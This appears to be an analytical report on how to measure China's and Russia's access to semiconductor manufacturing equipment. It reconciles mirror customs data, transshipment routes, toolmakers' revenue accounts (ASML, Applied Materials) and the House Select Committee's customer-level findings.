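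Free-trade zones cause mismatches in trade records when two countries draw their statistical borders in different places. Under the general trade system, a country counts goods as they enter its territory, including its free zones and customs warehouses. Under the special system, it leaves out some or all of those areas. The Singapore paper lists China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and the United States under the general system, so these mismatches are less of a problem for the main equipment routes than for trade with France or Thailand.

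Some differences come from goods that only one side counts. China leaves out equipment leased for less than a year and free replacements for faulty goods. For example, China won't count a replacement module that a toolmaker sends under warranty, though the exporting country may.

Differences in classification have a narrower effect. If the exporter declares a module as a machine and the importer declares it as a part, the two countries' records differ under each code, but the total for the six equipment codes stays the same. The total changes only if one side uses a code outside the set, such as the one for electron microscopes.

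Secrecy rules can remove a figure altogether. The *Suppressions policy* on uktradeinfo, the British customs authority's statistics site, describes three levels of suppression, the strictest of which removes every statistic for a commodity code. Government departments can request suppression if they think detailed figures would harm the national interest. Taiwan hides figures for particular goods and partner countries when a trader successfully applies, according to *About Statistical Confidentiality*, a page on its customs data portal. Countries with few toolmakers are likely candidates for suppression, because one company may account for nearly all of the trade under a code.

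According to UN Comtrade, hidden figures are usually still included in broader totals. An analyst can therefore compare a four-digit heading with the sum of its published six-digit codes. If the sum is lower, that suggests some figures were suppressed. The UN database lists Taiwan as "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified", so someone who searches for it by name may wrongly conclude that it exports no chipmaking equipment.

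When import and export records disagree about the country, UN Comtrade generally considers import data closer to the international standard. Exporters may not know where goods will end up, and customs officers check origin because tariffs can depend on it. Officers have less reason to check the origin of the many machines that China normally admits duty-free. If China puts an extra tariff on American goods, officers have more reason to check, but importers also have more reason to prefer another origin.

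### The 2023 records, partner by partner

David and Stewart compare China's reported imports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 with its trading partners' reported exports. The gaps below are calculated from their figures, which they round to the nearest $0.1 billion.

| Partner | China's imports ($bn) | Partner's exports ($bn) | Gap ($bn) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0% |
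| Netherlands | 7.5 | 6.8 | +0.7 | +10% |
| Singapore | 6.9 | 9.0 | −2.1 | −23% |
| United States | 5.9 | 5.3 | +0.6 | +11% |
| South Korea | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Malaysia | 2.0 | 0.7 | +1.3 | +186% |
| Taiwan | 1.9 | 1.3 | +0.6 | +46% |
| Germany | 1.1 | 1.0 | +0.1 | +10% |
| Israel | 1.1 | 0.5 | +0.6 | +120% |
| Austria | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Hong Kong | none shown | 2.4 | about −2.4 | about −100% |
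| All others, by subtraction | 1.6 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +100% |
| Total | 42.5 | 42.3 | +0.2 | +0.5% |

The totals nearly match only because large gaps cancel out. Singapore and Hong Kong together reported sending about $4.5 billion more than China attributed to them, while China attributed $4.7 billion more to the other partners than they reported sending.

One would expect this if equipment from many countries passed through the two ports. David and Stewart conclude that some of the exports from Singapore and Hong Kong were likely re-exports. It is much harder to believe that the two ports overstated their exports while half a dozen other countries happened to understate theirs by almost the same amount.

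The table doesn't show which goods took which route. Malaysia borders Singapore and reported about a third of what China counted as Malaysian, so much of Malaysia's missing $1.3 billion may be part of Singapore's extra $2.1 billion. Some Israeli and Taiwanese machines may have passed through Hong Kong, and Hong Kong's data on re-exports by country of origin would be a good way to check. If those re-exports included several hundred million dollars of Israeli equipment bound for the mainland, that would be enough to explain the Israeli gap.

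The Dutch and American gaps, at 10% and 11%, look too large to be explained by freight and insurance on such expensive goods. Time lags probably don't explain the Dutch gap either. Shipments were rising late in 2023, so more machines were probably in transit at the end of the year than at the start, which would lower China's figure. Indirect routes are the most likely explanation, though the records may also classify parts differently.

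Japan's gap of zero is also a little odd. China's figure includes freight and Japan's doesn't, so something else must have offset the freight. Some percentages are too rough to interpret. Because of rounding, Germany's gap could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%.

Legal re-exports produce gaps of this size, so nothing in the table is evidence of smuggling on its own. The same caution applies when analysts use mismatched Malaysian and Chinese records of server trade to look for diverted AI chips.

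### American machines from Southeast Asia

Transit explains why Singapore reports more exports to China than China reports importing from Singapore. But China should attribute goods in transit to the country that made them, so transit doesn't explain why China's reported imports from Singapore are so large.

Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift* analyzed Chinese customs data for 2025. China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by more than 34% to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Imports from Singapore rose by more than 17% to a record $5.7 billion, and imports from Malaysia more than doubled to a record $3.4 billion.

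The growth rates imply that 2024 imports were about $3.0 billion from the United States, at most $4.9 billion from Singapore and less than $1.7 billion from Malaysia. Imports from the three countries together therefore rose from roughly $9.6 billion to $11.1 billion, although the figures for the United States alone show a steep fall.

Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that the main cause was American toolmakers expanding their manufacturing in the region. Lam Research is building large capacity in Malaysia because its US plants can't meet demand, and Applied Materials and KLA both manufacture in Singapore. The three companies' revenue from China was also many times the $2 billion of direct imports.

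The types of equipment support Shi's explanation. David and Stewart found that in 2023, Singapore was China's largest supplier of chemical vapor deposition machines, and Malaysia and Japan were the largest suppliers of dry plasma etching machines. Singapore was also among the three largest suppliers of optical inspection instruments. Applied Materials specializes in deposition, Lam in etching and KLA in inspection. If Singapore and Malaysia were only passing on equipment made elsewhere, their exports would probably be a broader mix of companies' products, and China wouldn't record the two as countries of origin.

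Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment* drew on the same analysis but described US-branded tools as "routed through" Singapore and Malaysia, and presented the MATCH Act as an effort to close off that routing. "Routed through" suggests that finished American machines take a detour, perhaps to avoid a rule, but Shi was describing machines built in Southeast Asia. Those machines can still be subject to American law under the foreign direct product rule.

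Counting everything from Singapore as American would be just as wrong. The Dutch company ASM International, for example, builds deposition machines there. Adding all of Singapore's and Malaysia's exports to the American total would give an upper limit on American supply from the three countries, and the true figure could be well below it.

Relocation also makes the long-term trend harder to interpret. Silverado found that the United States' share of China's equipment imports fell from 23% in 2016 to 9% in 2025. But China's total equipment imports grew almost fivefold, so the value of those from the United States rose from about $2.5 billion to about $4.6 billion. The share fell because of competition from Japanese and Dutch companies, export controls, and American companies' decisions to build machines elsewhere, but country data alone can't show how much each contributed.

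### Why two American totals differ

Nikkei's American total for 2025 is less than half of Silverado's, probably because Nikkei used a narrower set of codes. The rule for assigning imports to countries could in principle also contribute to the gap. If Nikkei had counted imports by country of dispatch, American machines sent through Singapore would have counted toward Singapore's total instead of the American one.

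This can't be the whole explanation, because switching from origin to dispatch should raise Singapore's figure, and Nikkei's is lower. Nikkei's $5.7 billion for 2025 was a record in its series, yet David and Stewart counted $6.9 billion from Singapore in 2023. Nikkei must have counted fewer kinds of equipment, whatever country rule it used.

Nikkei Asia's figure for Japan also looks low. Nikkei put China's equipment imports from Japan at a little over $42 billion for 2020–2025, while David and Stewart's figures total about $38 billion for 2020–2023. Applying Bernstein's estimates of Japan's share to Silverado's totals for 2024 and 2025 adds about $25 billion, which brings the six-year total to about $63 billion. By that rough comparison, Nikkei's set of codes covered about two-thirds of the Japanese trade over the six years, compared with 43% of the American trade in 2025.

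That pattern would fit the omission of parts and inspection instruments, but Nikkei's article doesn't list its codes, so the exact difference remains unexplained. For most purposes, it is safest to use each series for its own trend and never subtract one from the other. Both series show a recent fall in imports from the United States, and Silverado's figures imply a drop of about 22% between 2023 and 2025.

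### When the importer stops publishing

Russia's customs service stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in April 2022, soon after the United States, the European Union and their partners restricted sales of chips and other technology to Russia. It later resumed publishing broad totals, but not the breakdown by product and partner that would show which countries were supplying chips. Analysts had to reconstruct Russia's imports from what other countries reported exporting, with no detailed Russian figures to compare them against.

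If China had published no import data for 2023, its partners' export data would have given almost exactly the right total for its equipment imports. But the list of suppliers would have been badly wrong. The data would have credited Hong Kong with $2.4 billion, and Malaysia would have looked like a minor source.

Russia is a harder case because many of its suppliers have reason to hide the destination. A German distributor that believes its chips are going to a Turkish factory will declare Turkey as the destination. If a Turkish trader then sends the chips to Russia and declares them correctly, they appear in Turkey's exports to Russia. If the trader labels them as something else, they don't appear as chips in Russia's mirror data. Some intermediary countries also publish trade data late or not at all. Others, such as Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods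 can cross into Russia without an ordinary customs declaration.

Analysts can partly get around this by looking for unusual increases in exports to Russia's neighbors. Suppose European chip exports to one neighbor rise from $10 million to $70 million a year after the restrictions, and the neighbor reports $25 million of new chip exports to Russia. The $25 million is the documented part of the trade through this route. The full $60 million increase is a reasonable upper estimate if the neighbor's own demand hasn't grown, but it is too high if a new electronics factory has opened there. Adding the two figures would count some of the same chips twice.

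Commercial data companies also sell what they describe as individual Russian customs declarations, which can name the brand, the seller and the buyer. These are far more informative than national totals, but their completeness is difficult to judge without an official total. A brand name also does not show that the manufacturer knew about the sale, since chips can change hands several times between the factory and Russia.

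## Toolmakers' revenue as a proxy for access to equipment

Customs records count an etching machine that an American company makes in Malaysia as Malaysian, while the company's accounts assign the sale to the country where the customer's fab is. Analysts therefore often use toolmakers' revenue as a proxy for access to equipment. But revenue includes things other than equipment and can be recorded months before or after the machine arrives, and nobody has added up the accounts of every foreign supplier.

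### Which country gets the revenue, and for what

ASML's annual report (ASML, 2025) assigns sales to the place where "the customers' facilities are located". Applied Materials' *2025 annual report* follows nearly the same rule, assigning revenue to the location of the facilities where the company shipped products or performed services. If Applied builds a machine in Singapore for a fab in Wuhan, the revenue counts as Chinese. The fab owner's nationality makes no difference, so sales to a Korean-owned plant in Wuxi also count as Chinese revenue, while sales to a Chinese company's fab abroad would count toward the host country.

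Both companies sell services as well as new machines, and neither divides its China revenue between the two. In 2025, ASML had €24.5 billion of system sales and €8.2 billion of service and field option sales, which include maintenance contracts, spare parts, software licenses and upgrades to installed machines. Applied's service segment brought in 23% of its revenue in fiscal 2025, and other products, including equipment for making display screens, brought in 4%. Until October 2025, the service segment also sold machines for 200 mm wafers, an older and smaller size. Applied has since moved those machines to its main equipment segment, which lowers its reported service revenue from fiscal 2026 onward even if customers buy just as much service.

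The split between system sales and service revenue can also change. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, explains that the company upgraded many EUV machines at customers' sites in 2025, which shifted a substantial part of EUV revenue into service. Fabs can evidently add capacity this way without buying another machine.

### When a sale counts

Some of ASML's rules for booking revenue are quite different from what a customs officer would do:

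| What ASML sells | When it books the revenue |
|---|---|
| Established type of machine, tested at ASML's own plant | On delivery |
| New type of machine, or one ASML hasn't tested at its plant | When the customer accepts it after installation |
| Large upgrade to an installed machine | Gradually, as the work proceeds |
| Spare part sold on its own | On delivery |
| Service contract or software license | Evenly over the term |
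| Finished machine that ASML stores at the customer's request | Before shipment, if the customer has accepted it and certain other conditions hold |

Suppose a Chinese fab pays a deposit in 2023 for an established model of immersion DUV machine. ASML delivers it to the carrier in December 2024, under terms that transfer control at that point. The machine clears Chinese customs in January 2025 and passes its test at the fab in April. ASML books the sale in 2024, China records the import in 2025, and the fab starts making chips with the machine some time after April. If the machine were a new model, ASML would book the sale in April 2025, after the import. In either case, ASML doesn't count the deposit as revenue when the fab pays it. At the end of 2025, ASML had €19.4 billion of contract liabilities, mainly payments for goods and services it hadn't yet delivered.

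Applied's accounts show a similar lag. Its order backlog includes some equipment that it has shipped but not yet counted as revenue, so a machine can be in a fab while Applied still lists it as backlog.

The amounts can differ as well as the dates. ASML's large customers sign volume agreements that include discounts, credits and sometimes free goods, and ASML spreads the total price over everything in the agreement. The revenue it records for one machine may therefore differ from the value declared to customs.

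### The totals for the five toolmakers

The most complete count comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained figures from all five companies. It found that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion on the companies' products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The 2024 purchases made up 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue of $97.5 billion.

The same figures imply that the five companies' revenue from outside China fell by about 13% between 2022 and 2024. China's purchases reached $38 billion after a 66% increase, so they were about $22.9 billion in 2022. The Committee also reports that China's share of revenue rose by 56%, which puts the 2022 share at 25% and the companies' total revenue that year at about $92 billion. Revenue from everywhere else therefore fell from about $69 billion to $59.5 billion. If it had stayed level, China's share in 2024 would have been about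 36%. Weak demand elsewhere added a few points to China's share, but most of the rise came from China buying more.

The $38 billion total covers different 12-month periods for different companies, because the Committee mostly used each company's fiscal year. The Committee also converted ASML's and Tokyo Electron's figures at fixed rates of $1.14 per euro and $0.0071 per yen. Fixed rates keep currency movements out of the growth figure, but they probably make the 2024 level about $1 billion too high, because the euro averaged only about $1.08 that year and the yen was also weaker than the Committee's rate.

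ASML and Applied publish enough to follow China's purchases into 2025:

| China revenue (share of the company's total) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, calendar years | €7.25 billion (26%) | €10.20 billion (36%) | €9.52 billion (29%) |
| Applied Materials, years to late October | not shown | $10.12 billion (37%) | $8.53 billion (30%) |

Quarterly figures are much less steady. Zacks, a stock research firm, reports that Applied's revenue from China fell 23%, from $2.55 billion in the quarter to July 2025 to $1.96 billion in the next quarter. Both figures match Applied's accounts. The later figure was only 8% lower than the $2.14 billion from the same quarter a year earlier.

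### ASML's China share: 29, 33 or 63 percent

News reports on ASML's 2025 results mostly put China's share at 33%, while the annual report's figures give 29.1%. Both are correct. The 29.1% is China's share of total sales (€9.52 billion of €32.67 billion). The 33% is its share of system sales only, as TrendForce reported from ASML's results presentation. ASML's *Form 6-K* (2026), which contains that presentation, labels the breakdown with the system sales total of €24.47 billion.

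Some outlets applied the percentage to the wrong total. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), for example, called it a share of "total sales", which would put China's purchases at €10.8 billion, almost €1.3 billion more than ASML reported.

Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* described the equivalent figure for 2024, 41%, as a share of units. This can't be right for lithography machines if the Select Committee is correct that China bought most of ASML's immersion machines and most of its dry ones that year. ASML sold 129 immersion machines and 245 dry ones in 2024, counting every machine that is neither immersion nor EUV as dry. More than half of each is at least 188 machines in total, or 45% of the 418 lithography machines ASML sold.

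Together, the two correct percentages show how much of ASML's China revenue comes from service and upgrades. A third of system sales is about €8.1 billion, so the remaining €1.4 billion of China revenue must be service and upgrades. For 2024, Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* gives China's share of system sales as 41%, and the same calculation leaves about €1.3 billion. Since ASML rounds its percentages, each result could be off by more than €0.1 billion.

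By this estimate, service and upgrades made up about 15% of ASML's China sales in 2025 and 29% of its sales elsewhere. China's share is probably lower partly because the country has no EUV machines, whose upgrades and upkeep bring in a lot of money. It may also be lower because many Chinese fabs' machines are new. ASML's standard warranty covers repairs for 12 months, so a new machine brings in little service revenue in its first year.

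Neither denominator is ideal for judging China's access, because both include EUV machines, which ASML has never sold there. Excluding EUV, ASML's system sales were €12.9 billion in 2025. China accounted for €8.1 billion of that, or about 63%, down from 66% in 2024.

ASML's sales figures also give a minimum for China's purchases of immersion machines, which the public customs data can't separate from other lithography equipment. In 2025 ASML's worldwide sales of everything other than EUV and immersion machines were €2.56 billion. Even if China had bought all of it, the other €5.5 billion of its system purchases would have to be immersion machines. ASML sold €10.3 billion of those worldwide, so China bought at least 53% by value. The minimum for 2024 is also 53%, which agrees with the Committee's finding for that year. The true shares were almost certainly higher, since other countries bought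 some of the cheaper machines.

The choice of denominator also matters for forecasts. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of *total* sales in 2026, which should be compared with 29% in 2025, not 33%. In January the company forecast total sales of €34–39 billion, which would imply €6.8–7.8 billion from China, 18–29% less than in 2025.

ASML later raised its forecast, mainly because of demand for immersion machines. According to Newsquawk's *ASML (ASML NA) CFO says low end of 2026 sales forecast range*, the chief financial officer kept the 20% figure for China but attributed the extra demand to other countries. The figure is probably too round to show the resulting fall in China's share. Taken literally, it would mean that sales to China rise along with the total.

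### Reconciling the accounts with customs data for 2024

David and Stewart put China's equipment imports at $49.2 billion in 2024, $11.2 billion more than the five toolmakers' revenue from China. The two figures need several adjustments before they are roughly comparable. The estimates below are in billions of dollars, and most rest on rough assumptions.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
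| Five toolmakers' China revenue | 38.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| Use average 2024 exchange rates | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Remove labor, software and other services | −4.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| Remove display equipment | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Convert fiscal years to calendar 2024 | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Add smaller foreign toolmakers | +7.0 | +11.5 | +16.0 |
| Add freight and insurance | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Expected imports | 37.0 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
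| Actual imports | 49.2 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Left unexplained | 12.2 | 4.2 | −3.8 |

**Services.** Service and upgrades were about 12% of ASML's China revenue in 2024, by the estimate above, and 23% of Applied's revenue worldwide. If the share for all five companies in China lies between these figures, their service and upgrade revenue there comes to $4.7–8.7 billion. Customs data do include spare parts, which the table assumes make up half of this revenue, so it removes only the other half.

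Machines for making flat-panel displays have a customs code outside the six that David and Stewart use. Applied's "other" revenue category, which includes these machines, was only about $1 billion worldwide in 2024, so the difference in coverage can't matter much.

Applied's fiscal 2024 ended in October, while Lam Research's and KLA's ended around the end of June. Lam's and KLA's 2024 figures therefore include the second half of 2023, when Chinese imports surged, and leave out the second half of 2024. It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the total. Applied's quarterly figures can change by $0.6 billion between quarters, so an allowance of $1.5 billion either way for all the companies together seems reasonable.

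The largest and least certain adjustment is for smaller toolmakers. SEMI put the world equipment market at $117 billion in 2024. Subtracting the five companies' $97.5 billion leaves about $20 billion for all other toolmakers. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market in 2023. Subtracting a similar share leaves about $16 billion for smaller foreign firms such as Canon, Nikon and ASM International. If China bought 42% of their output, the same as its share of world equipment purchases, it would have spent about $7 billion on their tools.

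However, the $97.5 billion includes service revenue, which SEMI's figure may exclude. Service was 23% of revenue at both ASML and Applied in 2024. If SEMI's total covers only equipment, the five companies' comparable sales were closer to $75 billion, and the same calculation gives $16 billion of Chinese purchases from smaller foreign firms. The Committee's estimate that the five toolmakers hold 80–85% of the world market could then also be too high. SEMI's total also includes packaging and test equipment, most of which comes from other companies.

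The Committee's charts cover sales to semiconductor facilities in China, as customs data in effect do, so both include foreign-owned fabs and these need no separate line. State-owned firms accounted for 69% of the five toolmakers' China revenue in 2024, leaving at most 31%, or about $12 billion, for foreign-owned plants and private Chinese firms together.

The middle estimate leaves about $4 billion unexplained. Part of this is probably components that Chinese toolmakers import for their own machines, which would be recorded under the customs code for parts but might not appear in the big toolmakers' accounts. Solar manufacturing equipment and used machines sold by dealers could account for some of the rest. The low and high columns are unlikely because nearly every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Adding up the China sales of the ten or so next-largest toolmakers would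 narrow the range more than any other improvement.

Using a different customs total would reduce the unexplained part to about $2 billion. TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) cites Chinese customs data showing $47.1 billion of equipment imports in 2024, including $14.3 billion from Japan. But this total probably covers a different set of goods from David and Stewart's. Bernstein's estimate that Japan supplied 26% of China's equipment imports, applied to David and Stewart's total, gives only $12.8 billion. The TrendForce total is smaller overall but larger for Japan, so it can't simply be a narrower version of theirs. It might cover the whole of heading 8486, which would add flat-panel machines and drop the two codes for instruments.

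### When sales stand for access

Using toolmakers' sales as a proxy for access requires some assumptions. Fabs must start using the machines reasonably soon after buying them. The five companies' sales must move roughly in line with those of other foreign suppliers, and a given sum must buy about the same equipment from year to year. If the proxy is meant to cover equipment from any source, a country's fabs must also have no good domestic alternative. Using China's share of sales instead of the amount also assumes steady demand in the rest of the world.

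Demand outside China has varied a lot. The table below splits each change in China's share into two parts: the effect of moving sales outside China to their new level while holding China's purchases fixed, and the effect of then moving China's purchases to theirs.

| Change in China's share, in percentage points | Total | Due to sales elsewhere | Due to sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, 2023 to 2024 | +9.8 | +2.3 | +7.4 |
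| ASML, 2024 to 2025 | −6.9 | −5.5 | −1.4 |
| Applied Materials, fiscal 2024 to 2025 | −7.2 | −3.5 | −3.7 |

ASML's China share fell from 36% to 29% in 2025, but about four-fifths of that fall came from higher sales to other countries. Sales to Taiwan almost doubled, from €4.4 billion to €8.3 billion. Four customers provided 61% of ASML's revenue that year, so China's share can change visibly if one of them builds a fab early or late. ASML's China revenue fell by only 7%, so using the drop in share to measure lost access would greatly exaggerate the loss.

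ASML's 2026 outlook raises the same problem. If the company's total sales reached €39 billion, the top of the range it forecast in January, and China's purchases stayed at their 2025 level, China's share would still drop from 29% to about 24%.

Price changes are less of a problem, but they matter over several years. ASML's immersion machines sold for an average of €72 million in 2023 and €79 million in 2025, a rise of 9%. A fab owner who spent the same amount in both years would have received about 8% fewer machines in 2025, though perhaps better ones.

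Some of the toolmakers told the Select Committee that customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, so they shipped Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. The companies had an interest in making the increase in Chinese revenue look temporary, but their explanation fits the decline in their revenue elsewhere. These delays make revenue a poor guide to when Chinese fabs wanted the machines. They matter less when revenue is used to measure access, because the fabs received the machines in 2023 and 2024, after the October 2022 controls.

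Backlog affects how to read the decline that follows, because a toolmaker's sales fall once it has worked through old orders, even if new orders haven't changed. Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026) reported that ASML had been warning since its third-quarter results in 2025 that China sales would "decline significantly" in 2026. The 20% it expects is close to China's share of its order backlog. Old orders can't fully explain ASML's China sales in 2025, though. Its DUV business there was stronger than it had expected, and a company already knows what is in its backlog, so some of the strength probably came from new orders or from customers asking for earlier delivery.

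A toolmaker earns the same revenue from a machine that is stockpiled as from one that is used in production. Service revenue offers a partial check, because fabs pay to maintain the machines they use. By the estimates above, ASML's system sales to China fell by about 10% in 2025, while its service and upgrade sales there rose by about 14%, as one would expect if fabs were running more machines. But the published percentages are rounded, which makes the 14% figure uncertain, and it is just possible that service sales didn't rise at all. Upgrades, rather than maintenance, could also account for the increase.

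**Falling sales.** Applied's China revenue fell by 16% in fiscal 2025, and the company has given more than one explanation. In its annual report, it warns that US export rules have limited what it can sell in China. The US introduced a large package of controls in December 2024, about five weeks into that fiscal year. But Applied attributes the changes in revenue across all regions mainly to customers' investment in equipment. When it announced its results for the quarter to July (Applied Materials, 2025), its chief financial officer attributed an expected drop in revenue partly to "digestion of capacity in China", meaning that fabs were still absorbing the large amount of equipment they had bought. Chinese machines may also have replaced some of Applied's.

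These causes should leave different patterns:

| Cause | Sales that should fall | Sales that should hold up |
|---|---|---|
| US controls that allies don't match | American companies' restricted machines | Similar Japanese and Dutch machines |
| Saturation | Most types of machine, from all suppliers | Spare parts and service |
| Replacement by Chinese machines | Types that Chinese companies make well, from all foreign suppliers | Lithography |

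Applied's China revenue fell by more than ASML's, which could reflect either export controls or Chinese toolmakers replacing Applied's machines. Applied is an American company, so US controls apply to it directly. It also sells the kinds of machines in which Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress, while they have made the least in lithography, ASML's main business.

General saturation is harder to reconcile with the customs data. Silverado found that China's equipment imports rose by $1.9 billion in 2025, to $51.1 billion. Applied's China revenue fell by about $1.6 billion in its fiscal year. ASML's fell by roughly $0.3 billion, a much smaller drop than in euros because the euro strengthened. So other suppliers, or goods outside these two companies' accounts, must have added nearly $4 billion.

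Japanese companies don't seem to have supplied it. China's equipment imports from Japan fell by 2.9% in the first half of 2025, and Bernstein also estimates a decline for the full year. Imports from the United States, Singapore and Malaysia together rose by about $1.5 billion, according to Nikkei Asia's analysis. Those from Malaysia, where Lam Research makes machines, grew fastest. Lam is subject to the same American rules as Applied. If its sales to China grew while Applied's fell, controls on American companies can't be the only reason for Applied's decline, and differences in the two companies' products or customers must also have mattered.

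## What customer-level sales records add

Lam Research's sales to China were $2.89 billion in the quarter to September 27, 2026, or 35% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026). A country total like this doesn't show how much came from SMIC, from a Korean-owned memory plant or from a fab that opened last year, or which models Lam sold.

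Lam's sales records would show the buyer, the model and the fab, all of which can matter legally. For example, the US license requirement for ASML's NXT:1980i, one of its less advanced immersion DUV machines, covered only certain advanced fabs, such as the SMIC site with 7 nm lines. Other Chinese fabs could buy the same machine without a US license. Toolmakers rarely publish such details. ASML told the Dutch television program Nieuwsuur (2025) that it never shares information about its customers.

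### What the Select Committee collected

The October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP makes the fullest public use of these records. Over 11 months, the committee's staff obtained data from the five toolmakers for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of fiscal 2025. The data included each company's 30 largest customers in China, its revenue from state-owned and restricted companies, and some license applications. Each toolmaker could comment on summaries of the findings before publication.

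The Committee assumed that the companies' data were accurate and did not allege that any company broke the law. It published mostly combined figures and kept the underlying documents private, so outsiders can't recalculate the results.

| Finding | Toolmakers covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of China revenue came from companies restricted as of February 2025 | All except Applied Materials | Fiscal 2022–2024 combined |
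| 69% of China revenue came from state-owned enterprises | All five | Fiscal 2024 |
| China bought 70% of immersion DUV machines and 64% of dry ones, by number | ASML | 2024 |
| Five restricted companies were among the 30 largest Chinese customers | Each of the five | Fiscal 2022–2024 |

The first row leaves out Applied because the data for Applied used an earlier version of the lists and didn't include listed companies' affiliates. "Restricted" covers companies on any of three US lists, plus their known affiliates, but only the Entity List directly limits exports. The other two are a Treasury list that limits investment and a Defense Department list of companies with military ties. CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip maker, counts as restricted even though it isn't on the Entity List.

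The five companies in the last row are SMIC's Beijing unit, the memory-chip maker YMTC, and three newer firms called SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn. The Committee calls them "top customers" but doesn't publish how much each one bought, and a toolmaker's thirtieth-largest customer in China might not buy much.

The state-owned share is more informative. It counts companies in which the Chinese government ultimately owns at least 50.1%. *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025) reports that these companies' purchases rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. The rest of the five toolmakers' China revenue, which came from other buyers, fell slightly, from about $13 billion to $12 billion. State-owned companies therefore account for all of the growth, unless many buyers changed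 owners during those years. This makes it unlikely that Korean and Taiwanese companies' fabs in China were behind much of the increase, a possibility that country totals could not rule out.

The Committee also concludes from the 69% that most of China's semiconductor industry is state-owned. That doesn't follow, because equipment purchases mainly show who is building fabs, and the industry includes chip designers without fabs, who buy almost none of this equipment.

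### Which lithography machines China bought

ASML's sales records show how many immersion machines China bought, a number that import prices and the company's published accounts can only put limits on. China bought 70 percent of the 129 immersion machines that ASML sold in 2024, or about 90. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), congressional testimony by a former White House official who favors wider controls, gives the same number and compares it with 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

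China was buying many more immersion machines while losing access to the best ones. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the more advanced NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i dropped to zero after the Dutch government restricted them.

How the fabs use these machines is less certain. The Committee says that the NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips and that buyers "could be diverting" machines from older production lines to advanced ones, but it gives no example of a diverted machine. ASML told the Committee that even its more advanced DUV models could make 3–5 nm chips only with advanced etching and deposition equipment, and that yields would probably be too low to make economic sense. ASML's statement doesn't rule out 7 nm production, which SMIC had already achieved.

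### Restricted now, or restricted at the time of sale

The 45% figure includes sales that toolmakers made before the United States restricted the buyer. Suppose a toolmaker has three Chinese customers. The United States lists fab A at the end of year 1 and fab B, which opens in year 2, at the end of year 3. It never lists fab C. The sales below are in millions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
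|---|---|---|---|
| Fab A | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Fab B | 0 | 60 | 130 |
| Fab C | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All sales | 200 | 200 | 250 |
| To companies restricted at the time of sale | 0 (0%) | 40 (20%) | 20 (8%) |
| To companies restricted as of year 4 | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 150 (60%) |

Over the three years, restricted companies account for 9% of sales by the first measure and 54% by the second. The first is better for judging whether the toolmaker stopped selling to listed companies, and the second for judging how much equipment those companies now have, whether or not they were listed when they bought it.

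The second measure can also change even when the sales themselves do not. An analyst would have put the restricted share of year 3 sales at 8% just before the United States listed fab B and at 60% just after. If officials tend to list companies because those companies are buying a lot of equipment, the measure will tend to show sales to restricted companies rising in the years before a listing.

The choice makes a large difference in the real data. In 2024, companies restricted as of February 2025 provided 20% of worldwide revenue at two of the American toolmakers and 19% at ASML and Tokyo Electron. Companies already restricted at the time of sale provided 2% and 9%, respectively. So the American companies earned a much smaller share of their revenue from buyers already on a list, but they relied about as heavily on the wider group that the lists eventually covered.

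The Committee argues that the gap between the American companies' 20% and 2% helps show that listing a company has some effect. But a gap would appear even if listing had no effect, because the larger figure includes sales from before the listing. A better test would compare each buyer's purchases before and after it was listed, as with fab A's drop from $100 million to $20 million. The report doesn't include such figures.

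It also gives conflicting figures for the trend. The three American toolmakers' sales to companies restricted at the time of sale fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024 according to the main text, but grew by 16% according to a footnote. The footnote may have swapped the two definitions. The main text is probably right, since it gives matching shares of worldwide revenue (3.4% in 2022 and 1.5% in 2024), but confirming this would require the original data.

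### When a new company does the buying

Fab A's purchases fell by 80%, but if fabs A and B belong to the same group, the group's purchases stayed at $100 million in year 2 and then rose to $150 million. An analyst who tracked only fab A would mistake a change of buyer for a loss of equipment.

The Committee suspects that something like this happened at Lam. Its report says that Lam "may have shifted some sales" from restricted companies to substitutes that the United States restricted later, "potentially" in December 2024. Subtracting one of the report's measures from the other separates out the later-restricted buyers, assuming that no customer left the lists in the meantime:

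| Share of Lam's China revenue | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies already restricted at the time of sale | 29% | 7% |
| Companies restricted later, by February 2025 | 10% | 52% |
| Companies not restricted by February 2025 | 61% | 41% |

Sales to the later-restricted companies rose from about $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion. The report describes a $900 million fall in one measure and a $2 billion rise in the other. The $2 billion figure understates the increase in sales to these companies because it also includes buyers whose purchases were falling.

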